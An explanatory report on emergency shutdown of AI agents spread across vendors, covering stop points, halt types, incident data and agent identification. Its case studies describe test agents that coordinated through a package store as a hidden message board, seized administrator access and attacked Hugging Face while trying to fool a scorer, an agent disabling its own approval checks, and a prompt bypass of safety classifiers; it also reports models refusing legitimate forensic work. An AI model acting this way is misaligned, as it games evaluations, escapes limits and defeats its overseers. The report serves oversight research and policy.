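# Who Can Halt AI Agents Built by Many Different Vendors in an Emergency

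## What has to be stopped, and who controls each part?

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model chooses actions and a program carries them out through tools and accounts, with little human involvement. Businesses use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to read, an agent can send an email, change a database or make a payment itself. The model and the program usually run on different companies' machines, and the accounts an agent uses often belong to still other companies.

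This split ownership matters when an agent does harm and someone wants to stop it quickly. In 2026 politicians and AI executives began to call for an "AI kill switch", and a bill before the US Congress carries the phrase in its title. The image comes from factories, where one big switch shuts off all the machines, as the Berkeley researcher Mark Nitzberg remarked in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026). For AI, such a switch is still more aspiration than reality. Different firms control an agent's stop points, the places in the chain from the model down to the power supply where somebody can interrupt it.

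### The model and the agent program

Most current agents run on a large language model, which takes in text and puts out text. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, makes this the starting point for any account of halting: a model asked to send an email only outputs a request, and the email goes out only if the program that holds the mail account executes that request.

The agent program, which engineers usually call the harness, is ordinary software that calls the model, holds the credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open accounts and services) and executes the actions the model requests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight functions, several of which directly affect how an agent can be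 stopped. One sets which actions go ahead automatically and which need a person's approval. Another limits the files and networks the agent can reach. A third handles retries and time limits, and lets an interrupted job resume from saved notes.

How much an agent can do depends heavily on this layer. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% with one agent program and 12% with another. The effect on safety can be larger. In an evaluation OpenAI developed in 2026, its models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when the company replaced a research set-up with the agent program and standing instructions of its commercial products.

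Perez argues that output in which a model resists its own shutdown does nothing until a program executes it, and that because the program is conventional software, revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it. This argument is sound if the model's output cannot change the program. But Gertler and colleagues point out that advanced coding agents now write parts of their own agent programs and settings. They describe a run in which an agent loosens a test, then gives a new tool permission to write, then disables the approval that governed the tool. Each step on its own need not look like a loss of control. A dependable stop therefore has to rest on controls outside the agent's reach, as Perez also concludes.

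### A purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to buy parts. The manufacturer is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work and sets its permissions. Firm A, the model provider, runs the model and answers requests from the agent program. Firm B wrote that program, and the manufacturer runs it on servers rented from cloud company C. The agent has a mail account with one company and a payment account with another. The program also holds an access key to a rival model run by firm D, which it can use as a backup.

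One cycle of work begins when a timer starts the program on C's servers. The program combines the manufacturer's instructions, its own notes from the day before and the latest stock figures into a block of text and sends it to firm A. A's model returns a request, in a fixed format, to email a supplier for the price of 10,000 bolts. The program checks the request against the manufacturer's permissions, finds that emails to known suppliers need no approval, and sends the message and the mail credential to the mail company. When the supplier replies, the program adds the reply to the text and calls the model again.

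This time the output is a request to pay €4,200. The manufacturer allows payments below €5,000 without a human signature, so the program calls the payment company and presents the payment credential, and the payment goes through. It then records the order number in its notes and repeats the process until it has ordered everything on the shopping list.

If firm A does not answer, the program waits and retries, and after a few failures it sends the same text to firm D. This automatic switch, called failover, works because the program stores the notes, which lets D's model continue a job that A's model began.

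Seven firms are involved in that payment, and each can see or access only part of it. Firm A receives the text but has no access to the payment account. Company C can switch off the server without knowing what the program on it is doing. The payment company sees only a routine customer payment.

### Six stop points

Perez identifies six points where a system like this can be stopped and names the party that typically controls each. For the purchasing agent, the points and parties are as follows.

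| Stop point | Who controls it | What a halt achieves | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Model provider (firm A) | The model issues no further requests | The program may still carry out requests it has already received, and may switch to firm D |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer (the manufacturer) | The program loses a tool, such as payments | The program may retry, use another tool or find another route |
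| The program's server | Deployer or cloud company (the manufacturer or C) | The program stops running there | Somebody can start it again elsewhere; A's model still serves everyone else |
| The model's servers | Model provider (firm A) | The model stops answering | The program keeps running, with actions already under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | The operator loses access to computing hardware | Chips already in place: export controls govern who acquires them, not how they run |
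| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The equipment at that site goes dark | Emails, orders and payments already made; the cut may also corrupt the logs |

Perez presents the list as a sketch, and its order is not a shutdown sequence. It also omits at least one option that Perez notes, which is to interrupt agents that work together by closing a channel they use to communicate. A group of OpenAI agents under test used such a channel in July 2026, when they exchanged messages through a shared store of software components.

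Firm A can refuse requests that carry the manufacturer's key, which affects one customer, or take down the servers that run the model, which affects all its customers. In both cases, B's program keeps running with its mail and payment credentials still valid, and its next step is to call firm D.

Firm B does not appear in the table. It wrote the software that executes every action, but it cannot stop that software unless it also hosts the program or can push an update to it. The companies at the other end of the interfaces have more control than the table suggests. The payment company, for example, can close an account on its own side whatever the manufacturer does.

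Lower down the chain, a shutdown affects more systems, and whoever controls it knows less about the agents running on them. A utility knows which building it supplies but not which agents depend on it. Whoever wants the power cut must first find the right hardware, and even then the building may have its own supply. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. At the processor level, a way to stop chips already in use is mostly a proposal, which calls for hardware that stops running unless someone renews its permission.

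### Pausing, restricting, revoking and shutting down

"Stop" can mean several different things at the same stop point, and the differences decide what is left running.

Pausing an agent means suspending its run, saving its state and waiting for a decision. For example, the purchasing agent's program might hold the €4,200 payment until a manager approves it. The pause may not stop everything the manager expects. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found in tests of common agent software that actions running in parallel with the paused one can still go through.

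Restricting an agent means letting it continue with fewer permissions, so that the useful part of its work can go on. For example, the manufacturer could set the payment limit to zero but still let the agent collect quotes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls this operation "narrow" and requires the new set of permissions to be strictly smaller than the old one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends narrowing, on terms the parties agree to beforehand, instead of revocation when full termination would cause significant loss.

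Revoking a credential makes it invalid before it would have expired. The agent loses the access that credential gave it, but its program keeps running, so a purchasing agent without its payment credential would go on reading mail and querying the model for its next step. Shutting down the agent ends the program's run but leaves its credentials valid, and a second copy started on another server could use them. An emergency will often call for both, and neither requires erasing the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends four recorded states for an agent (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that administrators do not confuse revoking with deleting and investigators keep the records they need.

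Halts also differ in how much they cover. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) proposes a similar ladder of measures for AI developers, from throttling a system's speed or its users' access, to disabling one capability, to suspension and shutdown. The measures also include moving operations that depend on the system to a backup. That makes sense for a hospital that cannot do without a service. But the purchasing agent's backup is firm D, so if a halt at firm A leaves D available, the agent only switches suppliers.

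### What a stop order has to settle

Somebody has to choose among these options under pressure. A stop order is an instruction from a person or body with authority to whoever controls a stop point. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the choice in terms of intervention levels, owners and actions. The levels run from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. An owner is whoever has technical control of the switch at a given level, and need not be the firm that developed or owns the AI system. The actions at each level range from narrow to broad. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole site.

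On their account, whoever issues a stop order has to be able to answer these questions:

- Where does the incident originate?
- Which intervention, or combination of interventions, would halt it with the least disruption?
- Who owns that intervention, and how can the issuer contact them?
- How will anyone evaluate the result and verify that the stop worked?

Suppose the purchasing agent starts to order and pay for goods that nobody wants. A supplier who raises the alarm knows only an email address, so somebody must first trace that address to the manufacturer. Blocking the payment credential is probably the least disruptive intervention, because it stops the payments without affecting A's and C's other customers. Either the manufacturer or the payment company can block it, as long as one of them can be reached at night.

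To verify that the agent has stopped, someone would have to confirm that no copy of the program is running at C or anywhere else, and that neither A nor D is still receiving calls under the manufacturer's keys. Inactivity in the payment account would not prove this. Verification is difficult because the records needed belong to different companies, none of which has an obvious reason to share them with the others.

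The right intervention also depends on the kind of incident. In one case Feldgoise and colleagues describe, a criminal misuses a commercial model, and blocking an address, a customer's access or a particular agent program may be enough. In another, an agent has escaped its contained environment without its deployer's knowledge. Stopping it may require several broad interventions at once and more coordination among the parties that control them.

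### One agent or many

Removing one indispensable part can be enough to stop a single agent. The purchasing agent has only one payment account and cannot spend money without it. Its model is replaceable, because D is the backup for A, and so is its server, because the manufacturer can rent another. So it helps to know in advance which of an agent's parts has no substitute. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, and that local interventions could have dealt with the incidents seen so far. Vermeer called doing the same on a global scale almost impossible.

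A population of agents has no single payment account. Suppose firm B's program is faulty, and thousands of deployers run it on several clouds with models from A, D and others. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, warn that the same flaw can appear in every agent started from the same specification. The agents then fail together, but control over stopping them is still split among many parties. Each deployer can shut down its own agents. Firm A could refuse every request from B's program, which would stop the agents that rely on A's model and have no backup.

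Reid and colleagues sort these situations by how much governance the agents share. An organisation that runs every agent can act on all of them by itself. Organisations that share a platform depend on its rules and on one another. The open internet has no central authority, so a halt needs many owners to agree, or someone with the power to make them.

Voluntary agreement has worked to some extent before. Perez recalls the Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading between computers in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the firms that manage domain names worked together to contain it. One participant later described the group as a coalition of the willing and said it could not force its members to do anything because they would quit.

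## How have AI systems been stopped so far?

Two emergency stops in the summer of 2026 are unusually well documented. In June, a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all users. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, shut out a group of agents that had broken into its servers. It did not know at the time that the agents belonged to OpenAI. For earlier years, Perez studied what ended, or failed to end, 1,213 reported incidents.

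### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was meant for the general public and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work.

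Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models on its cloud, raised the alarm. Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from the new model. The clock times below come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), except for the time the order arrived, which Anthropic recorded itself.

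| When (US Eastern time) | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11 | Amazon | Chief executive Andy Jassy warns senior officials about the bypass |
| Friday, June 12, early | US officials | They spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success |
| 1:00 p.m. | US officials | They reportedly give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | Commerce Department | Its order bars all foreign nationals from both models |
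| About 10:00 p.m. | Anthropic | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | US government | It approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| June 30 | Commerce Department | It withdraws the order |
| July 1 | Anthropic | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Anthropic cut everyone off less than five hours after the order arrived. Getting to the order had taken about a day, much of it spent on persuasion. According to Digital Today, a Korean news site relaying a Politico report, senior officials held an emergency meeting and waited about an hour and a quarter before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took their call. Three more calls followed.

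The report of a 90-minute deadline comes from an Anthropic source, who told Axios that officials mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no details. The deadline would have expired at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the order came. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue. The models went offline only after the request had become a legal order.

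A selective stop works only if whoever carries it out can identify the people it targets. The order to Anthropic barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and left its other models running.

The two sides still disagree about the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, complained that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models. Several weaker models found the same software flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, the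 head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it.

People on the government's side told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access. Some weeks earlier, the White House had already threatened export controls over access to Mythos by a foreign entity that it linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic ran the tests on other models itself, but the government's case is even harder to assess because, as Perez notes, the government has not published the directive or disclosed a specific national-security finding.

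The return to service took 19 days. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, but it also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover this stage, when someone must decide what has to change before a system may run again.

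### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The second case began as an OpenAI test with some safeguards turned off. The test used ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted on its own systems. The agents used Artifactory as a message board.

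The first public account described a single system that had strayed from its task, but two reports published on August 26 replaced that account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

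The other report, a technical account by OpenAI, is the source for most of the times below. METR's team did not examine how OpenAI investigated or responded, so OpenAI is the only source for those steps.

| When (UTC) | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI | A monitoring alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory, take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
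| July 7 | OpenAI | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents | They reach the internet again |
| July 11, 16:07 | Agents | They run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| July 13, 14:14 | Agents | Last action that Hugging Face could recover |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | It discloses the intrusion, source unknown |
| July 17 | OpenAI | It asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
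| July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI | A monitoring tool raises an alert about its own systems |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI | Responders begin to stop the test runs |
| July 20 | Both companies | They compare credentials and find the connection |
| July 21 | OpenAI | It discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face controlled the servers under attack, so it could close the flaws, rebuild the affected machines and revoke the stolen credentials on its own, without knowing whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the last recorded action, states that the company still did not know which model had driven the attack.

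Hugging Face caught the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts security signals. The agents' first command ran on a Saturday, and Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion the following week. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on any day. When its investigators tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run.

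The usual summary overstates how certain it is that Hugging Face's defences ended the attack. METR found that many of the agents' runs terminated early on July 12, for reasons its investigators could not establish, and that activity declined afterwards. Some of the agents may have run out of time.

Agents also remained active inside OpenAI after Hugging Face had shut them out. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. The first attempt to stop the runs came five and a half hours after that day's alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of the machine running Artifactory and created a new administrator account.

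The best chance to stop this had come on June 27. OpenAI ran the models, the agent programs and the servers, so it could have acted without finding or persuading anyone outside the company. Its responders had already connected the suspicious traffic to a particular test, but the staff on call judged that the test could continue. Even after the outage in July, the tests resumed within two days. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It now expects staff to pause a run when they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

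Accounts of how long OpenAI took to trace the attack differ because they count from different events. Perez writes that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had stopped it, which fits the interval from Hugging Face's public disclosure on July 16 to the discovery on July 20. The delay was nine days from the first command, seven from the last recorded action on Hugging Face's servers, and about one from OpenAI's own alert on July 19. Sources also differ by a day on when OpenAI first got in touch. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which relies on a talk OpenAI gave in August, puts it on July 16, a day earlier than the technical report does.

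The discovery was partly an accident. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside company, and they called Hugging Face to have them revoked. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server, and the two companies connected their evidence during that call.

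Shutting down the models took even longer. By July 23, OpenAI's teams reported that all work involving the main model's family had stopped. On July 25, the company ended all training and use of the main model. On July 29, nine days after learning what had happened, it found and shut down one more saved version that had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI was searching only its own computers for its own models.

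### One developer at a time

Neither case tested a halt across several vendors. In June the government dealt with one company, which ran the models and obeyed the order within hours. The order did not cover other companies' models, which an administration official told Axios were below the level of capability that caused concern. It also did not stop the agent programs that had been calling Fable 5, so the purchasing agent from the previous section could have carried on with its backup, firm D.

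The July attack came closer, since it ran through several companies' systems. The agents stored files in an account at the outside company, which OpenAI does not name, and launched attacks from a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) describes that application as the base for the whole campaign. But every agent ran on an OpenAI model in an OpenAI test, so OpenAI could end the runs by itself once it understood what the agents were doing.

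If half of the 700 attacking agents had used another developer's model, Hugging Face could have defended its servers in the same way, but OpenAI's shutdown would have left that half running. Somebody would have had to identify the second developer, persuade it to stop those agents, and check that it had done so. If those agents had used an open-weight model on rented machines, there might have been no model provider to contact. Hugging Face had considered that possibility while the source of the attack was still unknown.

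Both developers also cooperated. Anthropic objected to the order but carried it out, and OpenAI wanted the agents out of its own systems. Neither episode shows how long a halt would take if the owner refused.

### What ended 1,213 earlier incidents

Perez's study covers a longer period and a much wider range of systems. It uses a May 2026 snapshot of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, taken before either of the two cases. Perez set aside 80 incidents used to develop the method, then dropped 187 of the remaining 1,400 because AI was only incidental to them. The 1,213 left include incidents involving chatbots, deepfakes, driverless cars and the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX.

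In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was going on. Perez applies a strict test here, under which a product withdrawn after the harm was complete does not count as stopped. The other 241 incidents break down as follows:

- 76 private decisions, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts;
- 58 administrative or executive orders, such as the US grounding of the 737 MAX in 2019;
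- 41 court orders, one of which halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro;
- 34 cut-offs by a platform or cloud company;
- 32 technical stops built into the system itself.

The built-in stop, which most people picture when they hear "kill switch", was therefore the rarest. The low overall rate may be an underestimate, because the database contains only reported incidents, and these are less likely to include systems that an operator quietly switched off in time.

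Perez then examined what could have stopped the 972 systems that nobody stopped. In 340 cases, a way to stop the system was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but somebody would first have had to create either the authority or the technology for it. Perez classified none of the 1,213 cases as impossible to stop in principle.

In 506 of those 632 cases, the means to stop the system existed, but no person or body had the legal or institutional authority to require its use. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial disparities, but the courts that heard challenges let its use continue, and no other institution intervened. In the remaining 126 cases, the necessary technology did not exist. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that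 its cameras could not distinguish from the bright sky, and no system then existed that would have detected the hazard and braked.

The figure of 506 depends partly on how Perez classified harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes. Perez counted these as gaps in authority because he judged that the main thing missing was a legal duty to act. A reader who thinks the main obstacle is platforms' inability to screen such content reliably would classify many of these cases as technical instead.

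Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each coded the incidents without seeing the other's answers, and Perez settled their disagreements under a fixed procedure. Before the disagreements were settled, the models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop would have been feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still modest. There is no agreement figure for the finer choice between missing authority and missing technology. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

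For the systems that Perez classes as agentic, the pattern reverses. Among those where a stop was possible but absent, only 5 lacked authority and 30 lacked technology. Perez's category is broader than the one used here, although this looks like the most relevant result for AI agents. It includes any system that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. A car that fails to detect a trailer poses a different problem from an agent whose server somebody could switch off, so the claim that software agents mostly lack the technology to be stopped rests on only six cases.

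Agentic systems were stopped more often than others, in 38 of 120 incidents (32%), compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy. Nobody stopped the system in the other 82 incidents. Authority or technology was missing in 35 of these. In the remaining 47, according to Perez's coding, a stop was available but nobody used it. OpenAI's decision of June 27 came too late to be included in the database, but it was the same kind of failure.

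## How can responders tell whose agent it is?

In July, Hugging Face defended its servers without knowing whose agents had broken in, but it took days to find someone who could stop the agents. Responders may need to find out whether an AI agent is behind the activity, which running copy of the agent it is, and who they can call to stop it. They can have one of these answers without the others. A bank may know which company owns an account but not that a program is operating it, while a website may recognise that a visitor is an agent but not know who deployed it.

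The evidence of who runs an agent is usually spread over several firms. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes what the victim and the model provider can each see. The victim sees the agent's actions and the accounts and network addresses it uses, but not which of the provider's customers is behind it. The provider logs each customer's requests but cannot see what the agent does with the replies, and when an outsider complains, it cannot quickly find the right session among all those running at the time. Investigators can connect the two through platform records, payment trails and court orders, as they do with human attackers, but every incident then needs its own investigation across several organisations.

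### What agents disclose today

Few agents identify themselves in a way that an outsider can check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of a survey of agent products, documents 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025.

| What the developer documents | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| No default practice of telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
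| A stable name and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Traffic that resembles a person using an ordinary browser | 6 |
| Cryptographic signatures on web requests | 1 |
| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No way to stop it, although it runs autonomously | 4 |

The four agents without a documented stop were Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, users can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Staufer and colleagues recorded what companies publish and did not test the products, so a gap may reflect poor documentation. Only four companies sent substantive comments on their entries. Even a well-documented stop button is for the agent's own user, so a stranger whose website the agent is overloading cannot press it.

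Developers also have a commercial reason not to identify their agents, since a website that recognises an agent can refuse to serve it. The AI company Perplexity argues that its assistants work just like a human assistant when they fetch pages for a user. Amazon has threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, does not identify itself.

### Signing web requests

Websites have long relied on two clues to recognise automated visitors. One is the user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or bot gives its name, and which anyone can copy. The other is the network address, but an agent on a rented server uses an address that belongs to the cloud company. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a stronger method that engineers call Web Bot Auth. It works as follows:

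1. The agent's provider creates a private key for signing and a matching public key for checking, and publishes the public key at a fixed web address.
2. The agent program signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the site the request is going to and the web address of the public key, and it has an expiry time, preferably within 24 hours.
3. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.
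4. If the signature is valid, the site can log, slow down or block everything signed under that web address.

A valid signature proves that somebody holding a key published at that address signed the message. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Signing is optional, and an operator can abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major designed the method for honest operators who want websites to recognise them, so it helps more with a well-run agent that malfunctions than with an attacker's agent. The protocol also gives a website no way to warn other sites about an agent.

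Companies began using the method before the standard existed. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore among the signers, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai among the companies that check signatures. The security company CHEQ reports that Shopify and Google joined in May and June 2026, so the index's count of one signer, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, is out of date. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that only some of Google's agents sign, and not on every request, so a missing signature currently gives a website very little information. It advises websites to keep checking network addresses and user-agent strings.

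### An ID for each running copy

One signing address can cover thousands of agents, so to stop only some of them, responders need to distinguish one running copy from another. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent IDs for this purpose. Each ID would contain a unique identifier for one instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user and one history of interaction. The ID would also include attributes such as technical documentation, past incidents and links to any other instances the instance created.

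In one of their scenarios, an agent shows its ID to every service it uses, then malfunctions and floods several of them with requests. Each service blocks the agent and uses the ID to notify the company that runs it. After several complaints about the same ID, the company investigates and shuts down that one instance. Without IDs, each service could still cancel its own access token, but the agent could move on to new services, and nobody could easily tell that the complaints were about a single agent.

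The links between instances matter when an agent delegates work. Chan and colleagues describe a scam in which one agent creates many others, possibly at different companies, to make the phone calls. The ID of any caller would lead investigators back to the original agent.

IDs also have to resist forgery. Encryption and digital signatures already protect against an attacker altering an ID in transit or inventing one in somebody else's name. An attacker might also attach a genuine ID to a different agent. To address this, Chan and colleagues suggest tying the ID to each output, as existing standards tie a record of origin to an image or video.

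This design has a weakness when the purchasing agent fails over from one model provider to another. If firm A issued the ID at the start of a session, firm D would issue a new ID after the failover, with no link to the old one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a user could break the link by copying an old session's inputs into a new one, and failover does this automatically. An ID that survived the switch would have to come from the manufacturer or its agent program, which a model provider is less able to check.

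### Registries and customer checks

An agent's ID is of little use in an emergency unless somebody can look up who is responsible for the agent. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft from May, describes a card on which an agent's provider would publish its identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and keys. The official registry it would establish would list the fields a card may contain, rather than the agents themselves. Separate lists could point to the addresses where agents publish their keys. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announced a competing framework called Know Your Agent Operating System. Neither approach requires every agent to be registered, as cars must be.

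A registry entry or certificate is also only as reliable as the checks behind it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

Customer checks start from the account instead of the agent. Banks must verify their customers' identities, so a bank can attribute an agent's payment from an account to a legal person even if the agent carries no ID. Chan and colleagues note that many other online services know their users only by a pseudonym. A cloud company knows whom it bills, but a name and a payment card are weaker evidence than a bank's checks. Visa and Mastercard are developing schemes for purchases by agents, called Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay. Akamai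 says they share Web Bot Auth's aim of making automated visitors verifiable.

In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require IDs for large financial transactions, and that other services could slow down agents that have none. They advise against shutting such agents out completely, because IDs also have drawbacks and risks.

### Where the standards stand

No common agent ID had become an established standard by December 2026. Work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is furthest along on signed requests. Its working group adopted the Web Bot Auth draft on September 1. The draft expires in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

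Another IETF group maintains OAuth, the standard that lets an application use somebody's account without knowing the password. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group met several times in September to examine whether OAuth's old assumptions hold for software that acts with less human involvement. The proposals it discussed are at different stages, and discussing them does not make them standards. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reported on December 1 that identifying agents came up again in several sessions at the IETF's San Francisco meeting.

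The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it took public comments until April 2 on a project about identity and permissions for agents inside companies, and the project may lead to a demonstration. NIST then started a blog series with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and followed it on October 27 with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

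In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in across services, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025). South found that existing standards work well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems, but less well when it crosses between organisations or works for long periods without its user. South also warned that each vendor might build its own identity system. Responders to an emergency involving many vendors would then have to deal with a different kind of ID for each one.

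*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature than the infrastructure for identifying agents.

### Ten minutes at the payment company

The firms around the purchasing agent each see a different identifier, even if nobody has given the agent an ID.

| Party | What it sees | Whom it can find |
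|---|---|---|
| Supplier | An email address | The manufacturer, if the address is genuine |
| Mail company | The mail credential and the server's network address | The manufacturer as account holder; company C as owner of the address |
| Payment company | The payment credential and the server's network address | The manufacturer, with a verified identity; company C |
| Firm A | Its access key and the text of each request | The manufacturer |
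| Firm D | Nothing until failover, then the same as A | The manufacturer |
| Company C | The customer account and the server | The manufacturer |
| Firm B | Nothing, if the manufacturer runs the program itself | Perhaps a list of licence holders |

Suppose that at two in the morning the payment company's fraud system flags 40 payments in an hour, each just under €5,000. The company's records show the manufacturer's name, a contact number and the credential that authorised the payments. If the manufacturer gave the agent a separate credential, the company's staff may also see that software made the payments.

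A quick search of the network address identifies C but not the customer renting that server. If the requests are signed, the staff can also look up the address that published the key. That address might belong to the manufacturer, or to firm B if B signs for all its customers. The signature then identifies the product but not who is using it.

Within ten minutes, the payment company could block the credential and call the manufacturer. It would still not know which model the agent uses or whether a second copy is running on another server. Firm A could help identify the model, and Firm C could help check for a second copy, but nothing in the payment company's records leads to Firm A.

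### Tracing an agent that carries no ID

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent without its cooperation, by planting a marker in the text it reads. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, would ask for the trace on the victim's behalf. In the purchasing agent's case, the supplier might answer an order with an email containing an invented reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19. The agent program adds the email to the text it sends to firm A. The authority gives A the code and the approximate time, and A searches for the code in the requests it received around then. A match identifies the account, and A can then warn the customer or suspend the account.

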